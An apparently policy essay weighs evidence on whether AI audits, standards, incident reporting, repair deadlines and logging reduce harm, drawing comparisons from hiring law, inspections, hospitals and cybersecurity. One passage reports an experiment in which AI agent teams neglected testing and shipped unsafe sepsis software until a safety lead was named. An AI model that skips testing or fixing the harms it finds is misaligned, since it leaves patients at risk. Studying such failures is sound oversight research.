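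The sixth recommendation also conflicts with an idea under consideration in Australia. A review that the government commissioned after the Medicare breach suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The offence might make developers more careful, but it would also increase the legal risk of admitting a breach that nobody else has noticed, and Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the Medicare one. The government could reduce the conflict by reserving the heavier penalty for concealment and treating a prompt report as evidence that the company took reasonable steps.

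## Do standards and audits reduce harm?

In other industries, random inspections and independently paid auditors have reduced injuries and pollution. Certificates and compulsory checklists have a weaker record. Most studies of AI standards and audits measure whether organisations complied with a rule or published something, so they provide little evidence about whether fewer people were harmed.

To show that a standard reduces harm, a study must measure harm and compare organisations that used the standard with a group that did not. The comparison can mislead if organisations chose whether to adopt the standard, because careful organisations may be more likely to adopt it. Researchers call this selection bias, and it can make a useless standard look effective. Suppose that 100 benefits agencies use screening models. Fifty are careful and refuse 1% of valid claims, while the other fifty are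 careless and refuse 3%. A new standard has no effect on errors, but 40 of the careful agencies adopt it and only 10 of the careless ones do. The adopters then average 1.4% and the others 2.6%, so the standard appears to have cut errors by almost half.

The bias reverses when inspectors target dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a US programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Comparing these workplaces with ordinary ones would make inspections look harmful. Comparing them with their own past would make inspections look too good, because a workplace picked after an unusually bad year will often improve anyway. Statistical adjustment may not solve the problem, and *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that it can leave "highly inaccurate results". The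 best remedy is to choose at random which workplaces to inspect, so that the inspected and uninspected groups contain about the same mix of careful and careless organisations.

### Do organisations comply?

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain software for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

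In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion that people had reached. Each employer judges this for itself. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

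The published audits may leave out bad results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law may encourage this, because by Wright and colleagues' estimate, an employer that ignores the law risks at most $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad ratio could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case.

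Even the published ratios may be too favourable. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. They conclude that the ratios for many of the tools could fall below 0.8 once missing demographic data are counted. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants had left the question about sex blank. If all of them were women and only five advanced, the true ratio would be 0.6.

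The city did little to find such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city's enforcement department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

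Better enforcement would produce more audits but wouldn't show whether the law reduces discrimination. That would require comparing hiring in New York before and after the law, or with hiring in a similar city without such a law. The published audits can't support either comparison because they come from a small group of employers that decided the law applied to them and were willing to publish.

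Studies of voluntary promises have a similar limitation. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%.

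The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it didn't want to describe its security to potential thieves. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. The scores also can't show what the commitments changed, because the six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, and might have done much of the same work without the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report after six months what they did for each.

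### Do the AI systems improve?

The Gender Shades audit is better evidence that outside testing can change a product. It tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female. The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names two months later. By August 2018, all three had released new versions, and their error rates for women with darker skin had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

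In the same month, auditors tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. This suggests that being named in the audit made a difference, but nobody had tested these two companies in 2017, so their software may have improved too. A better score on one set of photographs also doesn't prove that the software works better elsewhere. On its own version of the test, IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 17%.

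No law required the companies to act, so publicity seems to have been enough, perhaps because each company could see its rivals' results. Publicity probably works best for products that anyone can buy and test. Outsiders can't test the benefits agency's screening model, and claimants can't switch to a competitor.

In a more controlled experiment, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested two parts of an operational standard, a named owner and a written requirement, on teams of AI agents. The agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one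 manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

The teams' software missed more cases, with a gap of about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The researchers then changed how the teams worked, repeating each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows the estimated improvement over an ordinary team across five models.

| Arrangement | Additional share of sepsis cases caught |
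|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points, which could be chance |
| Safety specification, written by the manager before work began | 15 points |
| Safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software | 26 points |
| Specification and safety lead together | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The test set contained 28 patients with sepsis, so 32 points is about nine more patients. Only the combination worked reliably across the models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Having agents review one another's work, the closest thing in the experiment to an audit, did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

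The agents' transcripts suggest why a safety lead helped. Agents in ordinary teams tended to stay within their own assignments, so they tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 76% of the safety lead's estimated benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification instead seems to have made the agents more cautious in their individual decisions.

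The researchers assigned the arrangements, so careful teams could not choose the safer one. But the harm was simulated, all the models came from Anthropic, and catching more sepsis meant spending more on treatment. The combination also worked less well in a second task, recommending news articles, where it closed only part of the gap for one model. The experiment is good evidence that a team of agents needs a named safety lead with the authority to act. It is weaker evidence about human organisations, though the Australian policy and legal teams made much the same mistake.

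### Are fewer people hurt?

Other industries have better data on harm. ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, is a useful comparison for ISO/IEC 42001 because both certify how an organisation manages its work. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. In the working-paper version, injury rates declined slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not.

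To reduce selection bias, Levine and Toffel matched companies on characteristics including earlier injury costs. Matching can't remove unrecorded differences, such as a manager who takes safety seriously and is also more likely to seek certification. However, ISO 9001 covers product quality, so any effect on injuries is a side benefit. A standard written to control AI risks could plausibly have a larger effect on AI harms.

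*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* compared 92 countries from 1993 to 2012 and found that 1% more ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% lower rate of workplace injuries. At that rate, doubling the certificates would be associated with a fall of about 3%. The association was stronger where laws on workers' rights were weak, so a voluntary standard may partly make up for weak laws. But countries that gain certificates often change in other ways too, for example by moving out of dangerous industries.

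Government inspections had a clearer effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that were randomly selected and inspected with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the comparison group. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs, converted from the logarithms in the study. The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

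*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, rated the causal evidence "moderate" because the comparison firms weren't chosen at random. The researchers didn't have the list from which California had randomly drawn the inspected firms, so they had to find similar firms themselves. The department still considered the result credible, partly because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

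#### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The best experiment on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

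Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change these incentives for half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The reform had four parts:

- each factory had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements
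- a technical agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning
- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The reform made such false readings 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

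The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if pollution follows a bell curve. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

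#### A checklist that worked until it became compulsory

Surgical checklists show the risk of extending a successful trial to everyone by decree. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals around the world that introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% among 3,955 patients after it, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Hospitals in many countries quickly adopted the checklist.

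Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists in 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before hospitals introduced a checklist with a similar number afterwards. Across 101 hospitals, deaths within 30 days of surgery or before discharge fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

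The checklist may still have helped. A true fall from 0.71% to 0.65% would have prevented about 64 deaths in three months. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to about 20%, but it rules out anything close to the near-halving in the first study. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes over time could have affected both results.

### Why do the results differ?

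An organisation can adopt a standard formally, by signing a policy, obtaining a certificate or ticking a box, without its staff changing how they work. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the surgical safety checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study, doubted those figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

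Suppose that the checklist cuts deaths by 47% whenever a surgical team uses it properly, as the results from the first eight hospitals imply. If formal adoption without proper use were the only reason deaths fell by just 8% in Ontario, then by a rough calculation teams there used it properly in fewer than one in five operations. The true share may be higher, because the first study could have overestimated the benefit, and Ontario's patients had less to gain since fewer of them were dying to begin with. Urbach and colleagues note that later studies matched the original gains only when hospitals added team training or a wider safety programme. Yet 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce their checklists, so a programme doesn't guarantee real adoption either.

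Incentives explain more of the difference between certificates and inspections. A company usually chooses and pays its ISO 9001 certifier, as Gujarat's factories once did with their auditors, while a government inspector can visit uninvited and impose a fine. In Gujarat, honest audits also mattered because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. New York's hiring law, by contrast, did not require employers to change anything, even when an accurate audit found a very poor impact ratio.

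The studies also measured different things. An inspection for workplace hazards should affect injuries more directly than a certificate for product quality does, so this evidence does not justify ranking all certificates below all inspections. It is safer to conclude that an audit needs an honest auditor and a consequence for bad results, and that requiring people to complete a form may change little in practice.

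### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

| What helped elsewhere | The position for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The organisation could not choose its auditor or inspector | Mostly absent. Companies choose their own auditors under the White House Accord, and most high-risk systems in the EU will need no outside assessor |
| Someone repeated a sample of the auditor's measurements | Rare. New York's comptroller rechecked the city's reviews, but only on paper |
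| Researchers had injury or pollution data for both groups | Patchy. Appeals reveal some wrongful refusals, but few people can tell that a hiring algorithm rejected them unfairly |
| Bad results could lead to serious penalties | Partly present. The EU can already fine developers of general-purpose models, but its high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| One check stayed informative for months | Often absent, because an update can change a system's behaviour overnight |

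Real adoption is easier to check in AI than in surgery. A ticked box on a surgical checklist doesn't show whether anyone read the item, while the benefits agency's audit trail can show how long a caseworker spent on a claim and whether the daily sample took place. An auditor can also have 300 old claims decided afresh at modest cost, the equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements. If the oversight body also chose and paid the auditor, the agency would have most of Gujarat's reform in place.

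For frontier models, a controlled study would be much harder because there are few developers and the worst harms their standards address are too rare to count. Suppose researchers want to know whether a standard lowers wrongful refusals from 2% to 1.5%, and rates normally vary between organisations with a standard deviation of one percentage point. They would need about 63 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three in each group, they could reliably detect only a drop of at least 2.3 points, which is impossible from a starting rate of 2%. Researchers can still run experiments inside a company, as Srinivasan and colleagues did with teams of agents, but these can't show how managers would respond to an outside auditor.

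There are enough benefits offices and employers for a randomized trial. A government with 126 benefits offices could introduce independent audits in a randomly chosen half of them, and in the rest a year later. During that year, caseworkers in every office would have to recheck a random sample of refusals, so that the audited offices didn't look worse only because the audits found more of their mistakes. The EU's high-risk duties won't provide such a trial by themselves, because they start on the same day in every member state. Comparing exempt older systems with the rest would bring back selection bias, because agencies can delay the duties for those systems by postponing significant design changes.

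## Do incident reporting and deadlines reduce harm?

Incident reports regularly lead organisations to repair particular faults, and data-breach laws seem to have reduced identity theft a little. Deadlines probably speed up repairs, although organisations often miss them. There is much less evidence that reporting or deadlines keep people from getting hurt, mainly because few studies measure this.

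### How a report could prevent harm

A report has no effect until someone acts on it. The table lists four ways a report about the benefits agency's model could prevent harm, and the evidence a researcher would need to confirm each one.

| Route | At the benefits agency | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A caseworker reports odd refusals, and staff reinstall the old model | The fault recurs less often than at similar agencies without a reporting system |
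| Warning | A second agency stops the same update, and refused claimants appeal | Those who received the warning suffer less harm than those who didn't |
| Patterns | An authority sees that six agencies have trouble with the same document | Combined reports reveal a cause that nobody had found locally, and harm falls once someone removes it |
| Deterrence | The software company tests more carefully because it would have to disclose a failure | Harm falls after the duty to report begins, even at companies that never file a report |

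According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on hospital reporting, near-miss reporting also depends on the premise that near misses and harmful incidents have the same causes. If they don't, an organisation could fix hundreds of small mistakes without addressing the causes of its worst failures.

### What does a rising count mean?

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose an agency has 1,000 incidents a year and staff report 10% of them, producing 100 reports. The agency then promises not to punish anyone who reports a mistake. The next year it has 600 incidents and staff report half of them, so the number of reports triples to 300 while the harm falls by 40%.

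Protecting people who report incidents can greatly increase the number of reports. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for mistakes they reported, and they filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001 parliament made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Controllers filed about 980 in the first year after the change, mainly because they were more willing to report, not because flying had become more dangerous. The extra reports gave investigators much more to learn from, but the count doesn't show whether near-collisions became less common.

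*What to do with healthcare incident reporting systems* (2013) warns against using report counts to measure error rates, compare organisations or track changes over time. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) notes that regulators in England used the national reporting system's data to assess hospitals. A regulator who treats a high count as a bad sign gives hospitals a reason to report less.

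The benefits agency can avoid this problem because its daily sample finds wrongful refusals whether or not anyone complains. If the sample finds 40 in a month and 10 of those claimants had complained, about a quarter of the errors lead to complaints. If a month's sample a year later also found 40, and 20 of those claimants had complained, complaints would have doubled even though the model was no worse. Without an independent measure, nobody can tell whether reports rose because the system got worse or because staff became more willing to report problems.

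### Hospitals fix procedures, but does harm fall?

Hospitals have collected incident reports in large numbers. England's system received 612,414 in the six months to March 2012, and about 1% of them involved severe harm or death. By one estimate, filling in the forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time health service employees.

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies published since 1999. Of the 35 that examined what reporting systems achieved, 33 contained evidence of direct corrections, such as clearer labels or new guidelines. But few measured patient outcomes, and the review found little evidence that these improved or that the corrections lasted. Ten studies suggested that reporting had changed an organisation's underlying policies or culture, but the review found no convincing case of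 this.

The type of repair seems to matter. Training was a common response, but only one study reported a direct benefit from it. At a Canadian hospital, teaching sessions on preventing incompatible blood transfusions did not change the rate of such incidents. A US hospital that introduced bar codes throughout the transfusion process judged the new system three times as safe as the manual one. At the benefits agency, software that blocks untested updates would probably prevent more errors than a course on the importance of testing.

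Even where results improved, reporting may not have been the cause. Death rates at Trinity Health, a group of US hospitals, fell by 26% after adjusting for how ill patients were, but the group was running several other improvement programmes at the time. Some studies may also have counted errors using the same reporting system they were assessing. If so, a drop in reports because staff had grown tired of filling in forms would have been counted as a drop in errors.

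In an earlier and more favourable review, *Safety and risk management interventions in hospitals* (2009), every included study of incident reporting described positive effects. The two reviews are compatible if "positive effects" include better procedures as well as healthier patients. Hospitals may also be more likely to publish successes than failures. Stavropoulou and colleagues chose studies for relevance without grading their quality, so their review can't establish how large any benefit was.

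Reports also miss much of what goes wrong. At one English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to surgery documented in patients' records. In an Australian intensive care unit, incident reports and medical records each revealed problems the other missed. The reports revealed near misses and equipment problems, while the records revealed infections and unrelieved pain. Stavropoulou and colleagues found no strong evidence that reporting was the better method overall. The benefits agency therefore has reason to keep checking random claims even if caseworkers report conscientiously.

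The clearest successes came from national systems for reporting drug injuries, where combining reports can reveal patterns that no single doctor could see. Suppose a drug injures 1 patient in 10,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 200 people a year would see one case every 50 years on average. If a million people take it each year, 100 are injured, and an authority would receive five reports even if doctors reported only 5% of cases. In Australia, reports of liver damage from the antibiotic flucloxacillin led to warnings, after which doctors prescribed it much less. In the United States, 75 drug products left the market for safety reasons between 1969 and 2002. These systems had an advantage over most hospital reporting systems because their definitions were fairly clear and a regulator could act on what it learned.

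More recent work hasn't settled whether reporting protects patients. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, whose literature search ran to June 2024, covers how staff report and what stops them, not whether reporting reduces harm. Hospitals without a reporting system, which could serve as a control group, are also becoming harder to find. German law requires hospitals to have an internal reporting system, and Hölzing, Meybohm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of the Implementation and Use of (Critical) Incident Reporting Systems*, found that 96.6% took part in one by 2019.

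Preventable harm remains common in hospitals despite incident reporting. A 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals, cited in the SAFE Loop paper, found preventable injuries or other adverse events in 7% of hospital stays. The figure might have been higher without reporting, so it isn't proof that reporting failed.

### Do breach-notification laws protect people?

Data-breach laws offer a better test because American states adopted them at different times. The laws require an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people affected, who can then watch their accounts or stop lenders from opening new ones in their name. Organisations may also protect data better to avoid having to send these notices.

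*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. It uses identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to test whether identity theft fell in a state after its law took effect, controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes.

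The estimated reduction changed from draft to draft. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reports about 2% from an early version covering 2002 to 2007. A later working version by Romanosky and colleagues put it at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. A reduction of this size would be worthwhile across a whole country, but a study with a slightly different period or method could easily miss it.

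A new law can also make people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to report it, which would hide part of any benefit. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting mentions of identity theft in two newspapers per state, and their result held.

The estimated effect also seems too large, and this problem is harder to dismiss. The working version measured all reported identity theft, of which company data breaches caused at most about 30%. If the laws reduced only thefts from breaches, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean that they prevented about a fifth of those thefts, even though 44% of identity-theft victims in one survey had ignored the letters. Companies may have improved their security enough to explain an effect that large, or the estimate may partly reflect something else that changed in the same states. Stricter laws also had no detectably larger effect than weaker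 ones.

Telling a regulator may help more than telling only the public. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring breaches to be reported to the state's attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes the method, called synthetic control. It compares each state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier trend was similar. This accounts for differences between states better than a simple average does, but the estimated effect of the law can still include the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

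Kesari also found that the wording of the laws mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Still, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of breach laws as "far from settled".

The weak response to breach letters suggests that the benefits agency shouldn't rely on a letter inviting 458 claimants to appeal, because some won't read or understand it. The agency knows whom it refused, so it can reopen the claims itself.

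### Do repair deadlines work?

Computer security has better data on deadlines than most fields. In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA began publishing a list of software flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Federal civilian agencies must fix each flaw by a set date, often three weeks after CISA lists it. Other organisations can use the list but are not legally required to meet its deadlines, so they provide a rough comparison group.

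*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a report by the security company Bitsight, used internet scans of more than a million organisations. Organisations overall fixed only 40% of the catalog's security flaws by the deadline. Federal agencies, for which the deadlines are binding, fixed 63% more of the flaws on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. This suggests that a binding deadline helps, although federal agencies may also have had more staff or closer supervision.

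The median time to fix a listed flaw was 174 days, compared with 621 for an unlisted one. This gap exaggerates the effect of listing, because nearly 60% of listed flaws were rated critical, twice the share among unlisted flaws. Listing made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity, but organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted critical ones. The list may have caused this difference, or organisations may have heard about the attacks elsewhere.

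CISA's own figures are further evidence that binding deadlines reduce long exposures. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, which had to meet the deadlines, and by 31% at state bodies and other organisations that had signed up for CISA's scans. If the federal share would also have fallen by 31% without binding deadlines, the deadlines made it 59% lower than it would otherwise have been. The comparison is uncertain because the second group volunteered for the scans and CISA was judging its own programme.

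All these figures measure repairs, and a repair does not protect an organisation that attackers have already broken into. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) points out that the recorded date of exploitation is usually the date on which a catalogue listed the flaw. Of the 366 flaws for which the study could establish the order of events, 307 had a fix available before the recorded date, typically about six months before. The catalogue therefore often prompts organisations to install a fix that has been available for months, and attacks may have begun at any time between the fix's release and the listing.

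Faster disclosure isn't enough either. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that the average delay before the most severe flaws were published had shrunk to about 33 days in 2024. The median time to repair them was still 1,668 days, more than four years. Regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications were faster, which the study tentatively attributes to regulation.

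Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives software makers 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. If there is still no fix at the deadline, the team automatically publishes the flaw (Project Zero, 2019). Schoen (2022), a member of the team, counted 376 flaws reported under this rule from 2019 to 2021, of which the makers had fixed 93.4%. The average repair time fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, according to Techzine.

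These numbers don't isolate the deadline's effect, because Project Zero had no similar group of flaws without a deadline. PortSwigger quotes Schoen's caution that companies may respond faster to the team partly because it will publish and partly because its reports are reliable. Publication can also alert attackers to a flaw that users can't yet repair. A similar rule for the benefits model would be safer, because publishing that it rejects a valid document would mostly help claimants.

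The 93.4% and the 40% aren't comparable, because one software maker can write a fix that thousands of organisations then have to install. Likewise, if the software company fixes the benefits model within three days, claimants are still at risk at every agency that hasn't installed the fix.

A very short deadline can also take staff away from other work. CISA (2026) tried to address this with a June directive that sets deadlines by risk and lets agencies postpone patches for less dangerous flaws. It warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies have three days to patch the worst flaws and 180 days to comply with the directive. The 180 days end on 7 December 2026, so it is too early to measure the directive's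 effect.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared institutions but did not measure how much harm each system prevented, so their cases are more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to have one.

One reason to include near misses is that excluding them can discard most reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that accepted only reports of major harm would have lost more than 99% of the reports. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and there is agreement in the literature that organisations shouldn't punish people for reporting their own near misses.

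Reporting severe harm is usually mandatory, and a mandatory rule needs a clear threshold. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers gave misleading answers or denied that a problem concerned safety. One later recalled its cars for the defect the regulator had identified. If the threshold is too low, important reports can get lost among the rest.

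Confidentiality encourages people to report incidents, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined NASA's similar system for railways by 2022, and some left because they thought it ineffective. The aviation regulator had involved the industry in designing the aviation system from the start. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily, because these companies compete fiercely and already withhold details of their models and training data.

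Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the decades in which aviation collected its two million reports, so neither the length of that record nor the number of reports proves that reporting made flying safer. The share of incidents that get reported is easier to measure. In the full version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US reporting systems. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and some add details about collisions already on file. An AI reporting system could likewise accept reports from developers, deployers and the people affected, and combine those that describe the same event.

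The response to a report affects whether people file another one. Health Quality Ontario lists poor feedback and a belief that reporting doesn't improve safety among the common reasons why health workers don't report. The benefits agency could tell each caseworker within a week what it had done about her report, even if it had done nothing yet. Follow-up is also harder when reports go to many different places. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 separate reporting requirements, some for the same incidents.

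### What AI incident reports have achieved so far

Driverless cars provide the longest record of mandatory reporting for AI. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. The reports let regulators look for similar crashes across a fleet and open investigations, instead of relying on complaints and news stories.

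The order also lets regulators act against a company that leaves something out of a report. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had already struck, and dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator didn't mention the dragging. The company later recalled its fleet to change the software, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. The case shows that a report can be on time and still mislead, so authorities need to check reports against other evidence, such as video.

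Researchers can estimate risk by combining crash reports with the number of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found that crashes nearly doubled in a year while the rate per mile fell. We can't attribute that fall to the order because it applied to the whole country at once, the cars' software was improving at the same time, and companies may have changed where they drove.

Public databases of AI incidents have no such denominator, and they rely heavily on what journalists notice. If the press covered half of all deaths linked to chatbots but only 1 in 10,000 wrongful benefit refusals, a database with 50 deaths and one refusal would represent 100 deaths and 10,000 refusals. Events in small countries or inside companies are probably also under-represented. Wei and Heim note that these databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the leading contributors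 to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies involved. The databases are good for discovering what kinds of harm occur, but they can't show whether a reporting law has made any of those harms rarer.

Official reports on frontier models also can't yet show whether incident reporting and deadlines reduce harm. California won't publish its first combined figures on incidents under SB 53 until January 2027. In the EU, OpenAI is known to have reported the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki, but two reports are too few to measure an effect. Even complete figures would be ambiguous in the same way as hospital counts.

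### Does keeping logs reduce harm?

The studies of hospitals, breach laws and repair deadlines don't test logging separately, so they can't show whether keeping logs reduces harm by itself. Logs probably help indirectly, but only if somebody reads them. Old records helped OpenAI find the Medicare breach and would let the benefits agency repay the people it wrongly refused.

Logging might also make staff more careful if they expect someone to check their work, but it could lead them to write less down. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer documents. A rule that specifies the contents of each log entry would make it harder to withhold information from the record.

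A government could test whether reviewing logs reduces harm by adapting the randomised trial suggested for audits. All benefits offices would keep full records of every decision, and someone would review them each week at a randomly chosen group of offices. This would probably be more useful than testing whether keeping full records reduces harm. It would also be fairer, because the other trial would require some offices to store only the outcomes, and their claimants would lose evidence they might need for an appeal.
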